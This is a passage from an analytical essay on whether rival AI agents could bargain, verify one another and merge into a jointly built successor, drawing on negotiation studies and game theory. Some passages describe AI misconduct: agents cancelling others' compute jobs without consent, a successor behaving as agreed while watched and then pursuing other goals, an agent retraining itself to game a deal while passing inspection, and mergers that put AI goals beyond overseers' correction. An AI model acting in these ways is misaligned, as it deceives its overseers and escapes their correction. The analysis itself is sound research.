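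All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the three parallel markets, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These were large differences, since the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference after accounting for the asking prices that people had set. The models differed in ability but came from one developer, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents whose training gave them different values.

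### Deals over several issues

A compromise goal would have to settle many issues at once, which in theory leaves room for trade-offs that benefit both sides. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that current agents rarely make full use of such trade-offs. Across its tests, agents ran out of time in at most 8.2% of negotiations, and talks averaged three to seven rounds. But even the top overall scores were far below the theoretical ceiling: 42.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.6 for GPT-5.4 and 34.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

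The agents' main difficulty may be in bargaining for what they want rather than in understanding the other side. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents information about their partners' preferences. In their written reasoning, the agents described those preferences accurately and early, but the informed side didn't reliably get better deals. Agents often offered what the other side wanted without asking for what they themselves valued most. In the earlier example, this would be like the paperclip AI noticing that its rival wants stars and giving some away without asking for planets.

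The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient.

This limits how well bargaining theory can predict what present agents would agree on. If another deal would be better for both sides, the one they chose can't maximise any weighted sum of their utilities with positive weights, so it isn't the kind of goal that Harsanyi's theorem describes.

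People also miss such gains. *PieArena* (2026) compared language models with people on business-school cases, using 167 human sessions at an elite business school. The best agents performed at the level of MBA students, so missing some of the gains doesn't make agents unusually bad negotiators, and more capable agents may miss fewer.

Training can also make agents agree more often. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-14B argue over dilemmas from opposed positions, such as cutting costs and maximising quality. They trained one copy while the other stayed frozen, and allowed up to seven turns of discussion. The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns before agreement fell from 2.3 to 1.9.

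But the training scored each agreement by how well it served "Collective Agency", not by whether it satisfied both positions. The researchers chose this third aim, an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A failed negotiation scored zero. The researchers also warn that faster agreement may be a sign of premature compromise.

In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One copy defends confidentiality and the other defends justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client to confess voluntarily. This serves both aims if the client agrees, but doesn't settle which should prevail if the client refuses.

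### Whether agents agree too readily

A high agreement rate would be less encouraging if agents were just giving in. Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026), in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, argue that language-model agents with opposed objectives drift into agreement that satisfies neither side. They say this happens because a prompt describes what an agent should want but gives it no mathematical goal to optimise, so nothing corrects the conversation when it goes wrong.

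This claim rests on earlier research and on behaviour that Liss and colleagues noticed while developing their system. Their main experiment instead tested a way to steer the agents. In 60,425 simulated visits to a financial company's website, a sales agent tried to persuade a visitor agent to contact an adviser, while the visitor resisted as its assigned character would. The opposed aims came from the agents' instructions, not from differences in training. With a simple prompt for the sales agent, 46.1% of visitors agreed to contact an adviser and became clearly less resistant. With the steering system, 78.1% did both.

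The steering system chose the sales agent's approach, but it also limited how much resistance the visitor could report. Once resistance had started to fall, the visitor could not report a higher level on the next turn. Because the system restricted the visitor's ability to object, the experiment doesn't show that the two agents found a better compromise.

Without steering, four of the six types of visitor met the test for a genuine agreement in more than 90% of visits, but the other two did so in 1% or fewer, so the results don't suggest that agents always drift into agreement. These figures can't show how common empty agreement was, because the test excluded visitors who agreed without becoming less resistant.

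The negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran provide a more direct test. For 200 of the items in each pairing, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than no deal. Buyers accepted a losing price at most 0.4% of the time on average, and sellers at most 2.3%. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%.

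These agents usually walked away from bad deals, and mostly failed to do so when a stronger bargainer pressured a weaker one. Each also had an exact price limit and instructions to calculate its gain before accepting, an advantage that agents bargaining over values might lack. The agents whose moral ratings drifted upwards in discussion had no such limit.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

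Agents can also fail to agree on anything before time runs out. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied users who wanted different things from a shared resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than their shared computing budget could cover. In the others, users shared a queue for merging software changes before a deadline, a fully booked clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The study compared a single coordinator serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could communicate with each other.

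The coordinator did better in all four settings. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in three of them.

| What the score measures | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of computing jobs finished, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Value of software changes merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
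| Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the separate agents. Models from other developers had similar problems. When information about clinic patients arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 92.6% of the time as a coordinator but 56.9% as separate agents. When all the information came in one call, the gap shrank to four percentage points.

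Many of these failures involved agents that never acted or acted too early, and had little to do with hard bargaining. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone had almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but about half the time that agent ordered before the message reached its working context. There was also some open conflict, with GPT and Qwen agents cancelling or shrinking other agents' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

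Letting agents message one another sometimes lowered their success rate. In the clinic, Opus 5's separate agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could share information only through the calendar and patient notes, and 69.5% of the time when they could also message one another.

The coordinator resembles a merged successor in that it has every agent's preferences and takes no side. Its better results support Dai's argument that merging would save the effort of bargaining and of passing information between separate agents. But they don't show that agents would agree to merge, because the coordinator already existed and the agents didn't have to negotiate its goal, build it or check that it could be trusted.

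The scores also measure results for the group, which can improve while one member loses. Suppose A and B each have their own agent and get results worth 4 each, while a shared coordinator would achieve 10 for A and 2 for B. The total would rise from 8 to 12, but B would lose 2 and would refuse the coordinator unless A compensated it.

Better instructions could also close the gap without a merger. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. This raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents to 95.3%, above the coordinator's original 84.3%. For the software queue, a team lead and a clear order of priorities raised both Claude models to 97%. Agents with different goals might not accept a common order of priorities so easily. Each result is also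 for a single model, so the results can't show whether differences in training would make coordination harder.

### Programs that read each other's code

Agents that reach a deal still have to know whether the others will keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where mutual silence means two years each and mutual informing means three, a promise to stay silent doesn't help by itself, because each prisoner still does better by informing. Anthropic had Claude agents play a repeated version in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected (the equivalent of informing) at the same time.

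Now suppose each prisoner must leave the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, stay silent. Otherwise, inform." If B submits the same program, both programs find a match, and each prisoner serves two years. If B submits anything else, A's program informs, and B serves at least three years. Neither prisoner can gain by switching programs. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stable outcome a program equilibrium.

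The matching rule is fragile. Even an extra space in one program would make both inform, so agents from different developers would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will stay silent, and stays silent only if it finds one. This seems circular when both players use such a program, since each program's silence depends on proving the other's.

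In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, showed that the two programs do cooperate. They used Löb's theorem, which says that whenever a logical system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both programs stay silent". If it had a proof, each program would find that proof and stay silent, which would make the statement true. So by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and the programs can find it even if they are not identical.

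Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a version that requires no proofs. With a 5% chance, the program stays silent without running its opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to find out how it would respond, and copies that response. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one stays silent without running another, which takes 20 runs on average. Every earlier run copies that choice, so both players stay silent.

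A player who submits a program that always informs serves one year 5% of the time and three years the other 95% of the time. The player's average sentence is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.9 years, which is longer than the two years they would serve by cooperating.

These programs solve the problem of trust without a court, an enforcer or a merged successor. But each player must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Each must also be able to analyse or simulate the other's program, which is a serious obstacle for language models because their choices depend on billions of parameters that nobody can read as a simple rule. An agent might run a copy of its rival in some test cases if the rival's developer allowed it. But the rival could behave differently in cases the tests missed, or when it could tell that the stakes were real.

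Agents could avoid this obstacle by writing a short program together and giving it control of what they are trading. For example, the program might hold A's computing time and release it to B only after B pays. The agents would then need to understand the program but wouldn't need to understand each other.

Program equilibrium works for terms that a program can measure, such as each side's share of computing time. No comparably simple test shows whether an AI cares about two sets of values in the agreed proportions. So for now, program equilibrium better supports the prediction that AIs would divide resources than the prediction that they would merge.

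### What present agents can tell about each other

Agents that can't read each other's code have to rely on what the others say and do. Anthropic tested how well Claude models detect lies. In each run, the model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. In runs with more frequent lies, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

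More capable agents may therefore be better at catching a dishonest partner. But the listener could compare the liar with three honest scouts. When an AI claims to value something highly, it may be the only source of information about its own values, so its partner would have much less to compare the claim with.

A false statement isn't always a sign of cheating, either. In the group orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues found that agents made claims about people without evidence in 58% of the runs with separate Opus 5 agents and 53% of those with Sonnet 5 agents. An AI judge identified these claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones. If honest partners often make false claims by mistake, an agent that leaves a deal whenever it detects a false claim will lose many good deals.

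A party may also be unable to tell that it got poor terms. In the two mixed markets of *Project Deal*, 28 people had an Opus agent in one and a Haiku agent in the other. Opus got objectively better deals, but only 17 of the 28 preferred their Opus agent's results, while 11 preferred their Haiku agent's. On Anthropic's seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated the Opus deals at 4.05 and the Haiku deals at 4.06.

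These deals involved humans judging second-hand goods, and an AI might examine a merger more carefully. Still, a weaker AI negotiating with a much stronger one could face the same problem, which Culp raised about DeepCent and Agent-5. The weaker AI might accept a successor that gave its values too little weight and never find out.

### Checking a successor while building it

The AIs' best option may be to build a new system together and check that instead of each other. To trust an existing AI, a partner would need evidence that the code it had seen was the code running, and that no hidden copy was following other instructions. With a jointly built successor, both AIs could inspect the machine before it ran anything and watch every program they installed. They could also design the successor to be easy to check, for example by keeping the parts that represent each AI's values separate. Existing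 AIs generally weren't designed to be easy to check.

The parents could also check the successor's training. Suppose they divide it into 1,000 stages and record the state of the network after each one, and one parent secretly alters five stages. If the other parent reran 200 stages chosen at random, it would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all five. If it reran half the stages, that chance would fall to about 3%. Different computers can produce slightly different results from the same training, so the parents would have to allow small discrepancies, and a skilled cheat might hide a change among them.

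But these methods only check whether the parents followed the agreed procedure. Watching the construction protects each parent from the other's dishonesty, but not from a mistake they both make. Both could follow the procedure perfectly and still produce a successor with goals neither intended.

Human developers have the same problem in *AI 2027*. The fictional company OpenBrain trains its AI to learn a written set of goals and rules. Its researchers then can't tell whether the AI is committed to honesty for its own sake or only as a means to something else, or whether it may have learned to be honest only about things its evaluators can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a conclusive answer would require reading the AI's goals from inside its network, which OpenBrain's methods aren't yet good enough to do.

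Parents building a merged successor would have to answer these questions about two sets of values. They would also need to know whether the successor would keep the agreed balance in situations that never came up in training. It might weigh both parents' goals as agreed while the parents were watching, then pursue something else after they shut down.

On an optimistic view, AIs capable of a merger would be much better than humans at solving this problem. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs pass on their values successfully, although humans had failed to give them the intended values. Merging AIs would have strong reasons to get it right and could pool their knowledge. This is plausible for AIs that far exceed human researchers, but AIs that are only somewhat better might be able to negotiate a merger before they could build a successor they had good reason to trust.

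The confidence they would need depends on the alternatives. Suppose two equally strong AIs would each get 40% of what they want from a conflict, 50% from a successor with the intended goals, and nothing from a successor with the wrong ones. Each would prefer the merger to a conflict if the successor had more than an 80% chance of having the intended goals. If they could instead divide their resources and each be certain of getting 48%, that chance would have to exceed 96% for them to prefer the merger. An enforcer could also turn out to have the wrong goal, which would lower the value of dividing resources. The choice would therefore depend partly on whether the AIs were more likely to build the successor or the enforcer correctly.

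## Whether the terms of a compromise would stay fixed

Even if the AIs build their successor or enforcer correctly, the compromise could change afterwards. The parties might reopen the deal and demand new terms, or the deal might contain terms that change automatically. For example, if a lease ties rent to inflation, a landlord who raises the rent by that amount is following the contract, but one who asks for an extra 10% beyond that is trying to reopen it.

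Rivals who keep bargaining can reopen a deal whenever their strength changes. In Dai's merger procedure, the parents shut down, so neither can return with new demands. But the successor might still shift its weight from one parent's goal to the other's years later, because both parents wanted it built that way. They would have good reason to want this if they disagreed about facts.

### Weights that follow the evidence

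Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all members of a group use the same probabilities. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens without that assumption. In his model, two parties jointly build a machine that will act for them over many steps. They have different utility functions, and they disagree about how the world works even though each knows what the other believes.

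The machine follows a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights, it always does two things:

- It judges how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs.
- It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that this party gave to everything the machine has observed.

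In symbols, after the observations o, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B

Here w_A is A's starting weight, P_A(o) is the probability of those observations under A's beliefs (given what the machine did), and E_A is the utility A would now expect from the action. The terms for B are defined the same way.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the machine then observes something that A had given a probability of 90% and B 30%. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these are 75% and 25%. A second observation to which A again gave 90% and B 30% would change the weights to 90% and 10%.

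B would have done well if the first observation had gone the other way.

| What the machine observes | Probability A gave it | Probability B gave it | A's new weight | B's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 90% | 30% | 75% | 25% |
| The event doesn't happen | 10% | 70% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Before the observation, A expects its weight to average 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 12.5%, or about 69%. B, using its own probabilities, also expects about 69% for itself. Both agents would willingly agree to these terms, even though their expectations can't both be right.

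Critch therefore reads the theorem as a rule for settling bets. Critch and Russell, who restated the result later in 2017, give the example of two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else they do, but it matters to whoever is holding the money. A jointly owned machine is in the money holder's position whenever its owners disagree about what it will see. If it could offer them another bet that both would like, its policy isn't yet Pareto optimal.

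### Why fixed weights fail

In Critch's main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

With fixed equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, because that scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15. Alice and Bob each get 20. But they could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice thinks red has a probability of 0.9, and Bob thinks the same of green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this plan.

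No fixed weights would produce the plan. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if it is below one-third, Bob does. If it is between those values, they get half each. At exactly two-thirds, halving the cake and giving it all to Alice score the same, so the robot could let the colour decide between them, but Bob would never get more than half. Critch's rule does produce the plan, because Alice's weight rises to 90% when the cake looks red, and giving her all of it then scores 27, compared with 20 for halving it.

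Critch's rule requires a successor to use each party's own beliefs, which removes one of the two reasons Dai gave in 2008 for sensible AIs to refuse a merger. In Dai's example of the alien safe, the parents refused to merge because a successor that averaged their beliefs would have left the safe alone. A successor that followed Critch's rule would value each attempt to open the safe as the parent who proposed it did, so it would make both.

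The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands on A's side with a probability equal to A's starting weight. If it lands on A's side, the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts. Otherwise, the world works as B believes and only B's utility counts. A machine that did as well as possible in this situation would also be following a Pareto optimal policy for the real A and B. The machine can't see the coin, so it has to infer from its observations which side came up. Since the starting weights are the probabilities of the two sides, the ordinary rule for updating probabilities gives the formula above.

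### How far the weights could move

Even a small disagreement could end up giving one party almost all the weight. Suppose the machine makes 10,000 observations, each of which can be high or low. A believes each has a 51% chance of being high, and B believes the chance is 49%. If 5,100 are high, A's weight ends up about 3,000 times B's. Almost nobody would call this a serious disagreement, so a party that signed without doing the calculation could be very surprised by the result.

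But this assumes that neither party can learn from the results. If B starts out unsure of the true rate, its predictions improve as results come in and soon match A's. The weights then stop moving, so B loses some of its weight early on and keeps the rest. I therefore expect the largest shifts between parties that are slow to learn, or that disagree about something the machine observes only a few times.

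A 2018 experiment shows that certainty can be dangerous for a party to such a deal. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent that moves around a grid on behalf of two parties. Party 1 wants it to reach one goal and believes every move works as intended. Party 2 wants it to reach a different goal and believes the ground is icy, so a fifth of moves go wrong.

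When every move worked, the agent first headed for Party 2's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned and went to Party 1's goal. Each success had multiplied Party 1's weight relative to Party 2's by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so eight of them had raised it about sixfold. When the researchers made the ground icy, the first move slipped. Party 1 had given a slip a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero, and no later evidence could have raised it again.

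### When the loser regrets the bet

Desai and colleagues also tracked what the losing party expected to get. They simulated the agent's future 100 times from each point on its route, using that party's beliefs. In the run without ice, Party 2's expectations held up until the agent turned away, then dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues point out that parties in this position may be tempted to end their cooperation.

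Terms that adjust can give a party a reason to reopen the deal. Critch and Russell think explicit bets could make contracts easier to agree on, provided the parties are still willing to honour the contracts after the bets are settled. They expect that in real life the parties will usually keep some control over the machine, but they leave that case for later work. The theorem applies as it stands in the unusual case of a merged successor whose parent agents have shut down.

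Parents that still existed would also find it hard to tell an agreed adjustment from a breach. B would see the successor doing more and more for A whether A had predicted better, in which case the deal requires it, or had tampered with the successor. To tell which had happened, B would need the successor's record of observations as well as the formula.

The parties could avoid most of this by settling their disagreement first. If they gave the same probabilities to everything the machine might see, both weights would always be multiplied by the same number, and the result would be Harsanyi's fixed weights. Dai's merging AIs were already supposed to give the successor all their information. However, a party with better information could bargain with it. Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower weight in return for what Bob knows, and notes that the parties may have reasons to misreport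 their beliefs. His theorem doesn't cover either problem or determine the starting weights.

### Dai's reply

A reader of Dai's 2019 post on coordination between AIs raised Critch's result as a complication, since it implies that merging agents would bet their future shares of the merged utility function. Dai replied that this might not matter. Dai argued that if AIs can merge, they will use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents with such a procedure merge into another agent of the same kind. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory might already have this property. An agent that follows this theory sticks to the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything, instead of revising its aims as it learns.

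This is a conjecture. Dai hadn't spent much time on it and set aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics, as Critch's paper does too.

The idea that the terms would stay fixed has some support in Critch's own proof, which starts from weights that never change. Judged in advance, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a fixed weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated with that party's beliefs. Changing weights appear only when the machine works out what this policy requires at a later step. An updateless successor could keep maximising the original sum forever without treating its weights as having changed.

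But it would still give Alice the red cake. If Dai is right, a merged AI could keep a single decision rule for its whole existence, which matters for whether merging is a coherent idea. This wouldn't reassure a parent about how much the successor would do for the parent's goal in 50 years, because the successor would behave the same way under either description.

### Members who discount the future differently

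The balance between two goals can shift even if the parties agree on every fact. Many agents in economic models value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per period values a benefit at 90% of its immediate value if it is one period away, and at 81% if it is two periods away.

Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.9, B has one of 0.5, and a group plan gives them equal weights at the start. A values an outcome in period 5 at 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 of what it would be worth immediately, while B values it at only 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. A's preferences therefore get about 95% of the weight in the group's plan for period 5.

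| Period being planned for | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's effective weight | 50% | 64% | 76% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| B's effective weight | 50% | 36% | 24% | 15% | 9% | 5% |

B doesn't object at the start, because it hardly cares about period 5 and gets more say over the early periods in exchange. But the agents may abandon their plan when period 5 arrives. Suppose a joint project could finish then and be worth 10 to each agent, or finish one period later and be worth 13 to each. Valued from period 0, finishing in period 5 is worth a total of 6.2 and waiting is worth 7.1, so the agents plan to wait. If they plan afresh in period 5 with equal weights, finishing at once is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and waiting is worth 13 × 0.9 + 13 × 0.5 = 18.2, so they finish at once instead.

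Neither agent has changed its mind, since A wanted to wait all along and B never did. Economists call the group's behaviour time inconsistent. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved that if members with different discount factors choose a common stream of benefits, any method that respects their unanimous preferences must either be time inconsistent or follow one member alone. In their laboratory experiments, people chose streams of payments for groups whose members discounted at different rates. Three-quarters were more impatient about immediate payments than about later ones, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition.

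Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that that definition also requires the group to rank future plans in the same way at every date. Without that extra requirement, a group can stick to its plan by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period, which gives the weights in the table. Millner and Heal also point out that the people in the experiments made one-off choices. Nobody asked them later whether they wanted to overturn an earlier plan, so the results can't show that they would have.

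I think Millner and Heal are right, and their argument implies that a group whose members have different discount factors can't keep both its plan and its members' weights fixed. If the group keeps its plan, influence passes steadily to its most patient member. If it goes back to equal weights every period, it will keep overturning its plans.

Millner and Heal give the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them half each. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share on wild living, while Bertha has saved. A planner who sticks to the original division transfers nothing between them. A planner who starts afresh with equal weights takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada, who spends them too. Most people would find the second planner unfair, and an AI in Bertha's position would have little reason to save if it expected its savings to be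 redistributed this way.

The twins can also avoid this problem more easily than a group with a joint project, because each can spend her own half at her own pace. AIs that divided their resources could do the same without agreeing on how patient to be. The difficulty is greatest for plans in which the same resources serve both goals, and those are the plans that made merging attractive.

Some evidence from human groups suggests that keeping the plan is realistic. According to Millner and Heal, a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues found considerable support for a model in which the partners' weights shift over time as the formula requires, and firmly rejected the idea that couples act as if they shared one discount factor.

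### Agreements that both sides would rather rewrite

A merged successor could follow the original plan because it has nobody to renegotiate with. Parties that keep their own goals need a reason to stick to a deal, usually that the other side will punish them if they don't. But if a punishment hurts both sides, both would rather skip it when the time comes, and a party that expects this has no reason to fear it. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies this problem.

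Suppose A and B play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. The table compares two responses to A cheating in round 1.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 2, B: 2 |
| A cheats, and neither ever cooperates again | A: 3, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
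| A cheats, then cooperates for one round while B doesn't | A: 3, B: −1 | A: −1, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 2 |

After A has cheated, both agents would do better to go back to getting 2 each than to end cooperation for good. A can propose this, and B would hurt itself by refusing, so the threat to end cooperation permanently may not be the stronger deterrent it appears to be.

The one-round penalty doesn't have this problem, because B gets 3 points during the penalty and only 2 if it forgives A. A will accept the penalty if it cares enough about the future. Refusing to cooperate in round 2 would gain A 1 point, but A would then have to serve the penalty in round 3 and lose 3 points. Cheating in the first place would bring the same gain and loss, so A will avoid both as long as its discount factor is above a third.

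Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never reaches a stage that both sides would prefer to swap for another stage of the same agreement. It is strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement would be better for both. Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof agreement.

Even the weaker test can rule out a lot. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of stone-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1 and a tie gives both players nothing. The players could average 1/2 each by arranging never to tie, but the only result that survives renegotiation is an average of 1/3 each, which they would get by playing at random. This is because the offender can always find a move that earns it at least as much as the punisher, so every punishment hurts both.

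Lopsided deals are also vulnerable. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two sellers who compete on price and want to share a monopoly's profits, each seller needs almost a third of the total for the deal to survive. If the sellers compete by choosing how much to produce, a ninth is enough. The party with the small share is hard to punish because it has little to lose. A very unequal compromise between AIs that kept their own resources could be fragile for the same reason, even if it reflected their strength when they made it.

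*A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) gave a counterexample to one step in this work's proof that certain conditions are enough for a deal to survive, then repaired the proof with slightly more demanding conditions. The correction concerns which deals are sure to last, so it gives no reason to think lopsided deals would last.

The outlook for two patient agents is still fairly encouraging. Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game, though not stone-paper-scissors, has at least one efficient agreement that passes the weaker test, if the game is repeated forever and the players are patient enough.

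An enforcer that A and B couldn't switch off, even by mutual consent, could carry out punishments that both of them regretted, so the threat of ending cooperation for good would work again. This would make the deal more secure but mistakes in it more harmful, since a false alarm about cheating could end cooperation between two agents that had both kept their word.

Renegotiation-proofness protects a deal only against changes that both sides want. But in the earlier four-period example, the rising side forces new terms on the declining one, and no choice of punishments can prevent this if the rising side can win a fight.

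### Past deals as precedents

Terms can stay the same even when agents bargain constantly. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a new unit of some good in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit itself to a demand of at least half. If their demands clash, they destroy that period's good. If both stay flexible, they repeat their last successful division.

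An agent that gives way in this model therefore loses more than one period's share, because it also sets a precedent. Pei shows that precedents can keep the terms fair. If they had no effect, no player would ever commit to a demand for less than everything. With precedents, there are stable patterns of play in which both players insist on exactly half in almost every period, provided they are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly. They accept this small loss each time because an agent that stayed flexible too often would tempt the other to demand everything and make that the new starting point. These patterns are also close to renegotiation-proof, because there is almost no stage at which both players could gain much by changing them.

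Pei's result is a useful answer to the idea that rivals' terms must always drift, but it proves only that patterns with fixed terms exist. The same game has wasteful patterns in which the players keep clashing. The two players are also equally strong throughout, and rivals whose strength kept changing would have less reason to treat the last division as a precedent.

### Newcomers

Developers release new models every few months, so if today's AIs made a deal, they would soon face parties that weren't part of it. How much a newcomer could demand depends on whether the existing parties have merged.

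Suppose A, B and C would all get nothing without a deal, and each values computing time by the square root of its share. If the three bargain together, Nash's rule gives each a third. If A and B have already merged when C arrives, the rule treats their successor as a single party. C then gets half, and A's and B's original goals get a quarter each.

Merging first looks like a mistake here, which seems to contradict Alexander's argument that a merged AI presents a united front. The results differ because the disagreement points differ. If the three valued computing time linearly, and failing to agree meant a war that the successor had a two-thirds chance of winning, with equal losses on both sides, Nash's rule would give the successor two-thirds of the computing time. A merger helps against newcomers if the alternative to a deal is a fight, but it can hurt if the alternative is that nothing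 gets done.

If the parties haven't merged, a newcomer might replace one of them. Suppose A has data, B has chips, and neither can do anything alone, so they share the proceeds equally. If C then arrives with the same chips, A can tell B to accept a much smaller share or lose the business to C. B is worse off, although it kept every promise and is as capable as before. B could have protected itself with a term that fixed in advance how the shares would change if someone like C appeared.

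The terms of a compromise might also change when new versions replace the existing agents. Millner and Heal contrast their twins with a country that discovers a huge oil field. Each generation decides how much oil to extract by weighing its own members' views about the future. Earlier citizens, who might have wanted a different plan, have no vote. Millner and Heal think it more realistic in such cases to expect each group to start afresh. If a developer replaced A with a new model every six months, and each version bargained for itself, a deal among agents might resemble the oil field more than the twins' inheritance.

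### Changes in a member's values

A developer might also retrain an agent that had already made a deal. Suppose A and B have agreed on the mixed plan in the shipping example, and A's developer then retrains A to care about emissions instead of speed. Sending everything by sea is now better for both agents, since B cares about cost. They would surely reopen the agreement, because the air freight it requires for urgent goods would waste money on a goal neither agent has.

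A merged successor couldn't revise the terms of the compromise that created it. It would keep paying for air freight on behalf of a parent AI that had shut down, even if that parent's developer had long since decided that speed didn't matter. Because its terms are permanent, a merger avoids the commitment problem, but it also preserves any mistake or outdated wish that went into it. This matters most for AIs whose human overseers expect to correct their values later.

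The parties could instead agree to serve whatever values each member has at the time. But then a member could gain by changing its values on purpose. When A and B divided computing time under Nash's rule, A could get a larger share by lying about how much it valued extra hours. An agent that could retrain itself could make the claim true instead, get the larger share and pass any inspection of its goals. A deal that counted only the values its members had when they signed would remove this incentive, but the parties would go on paying for the air freight.
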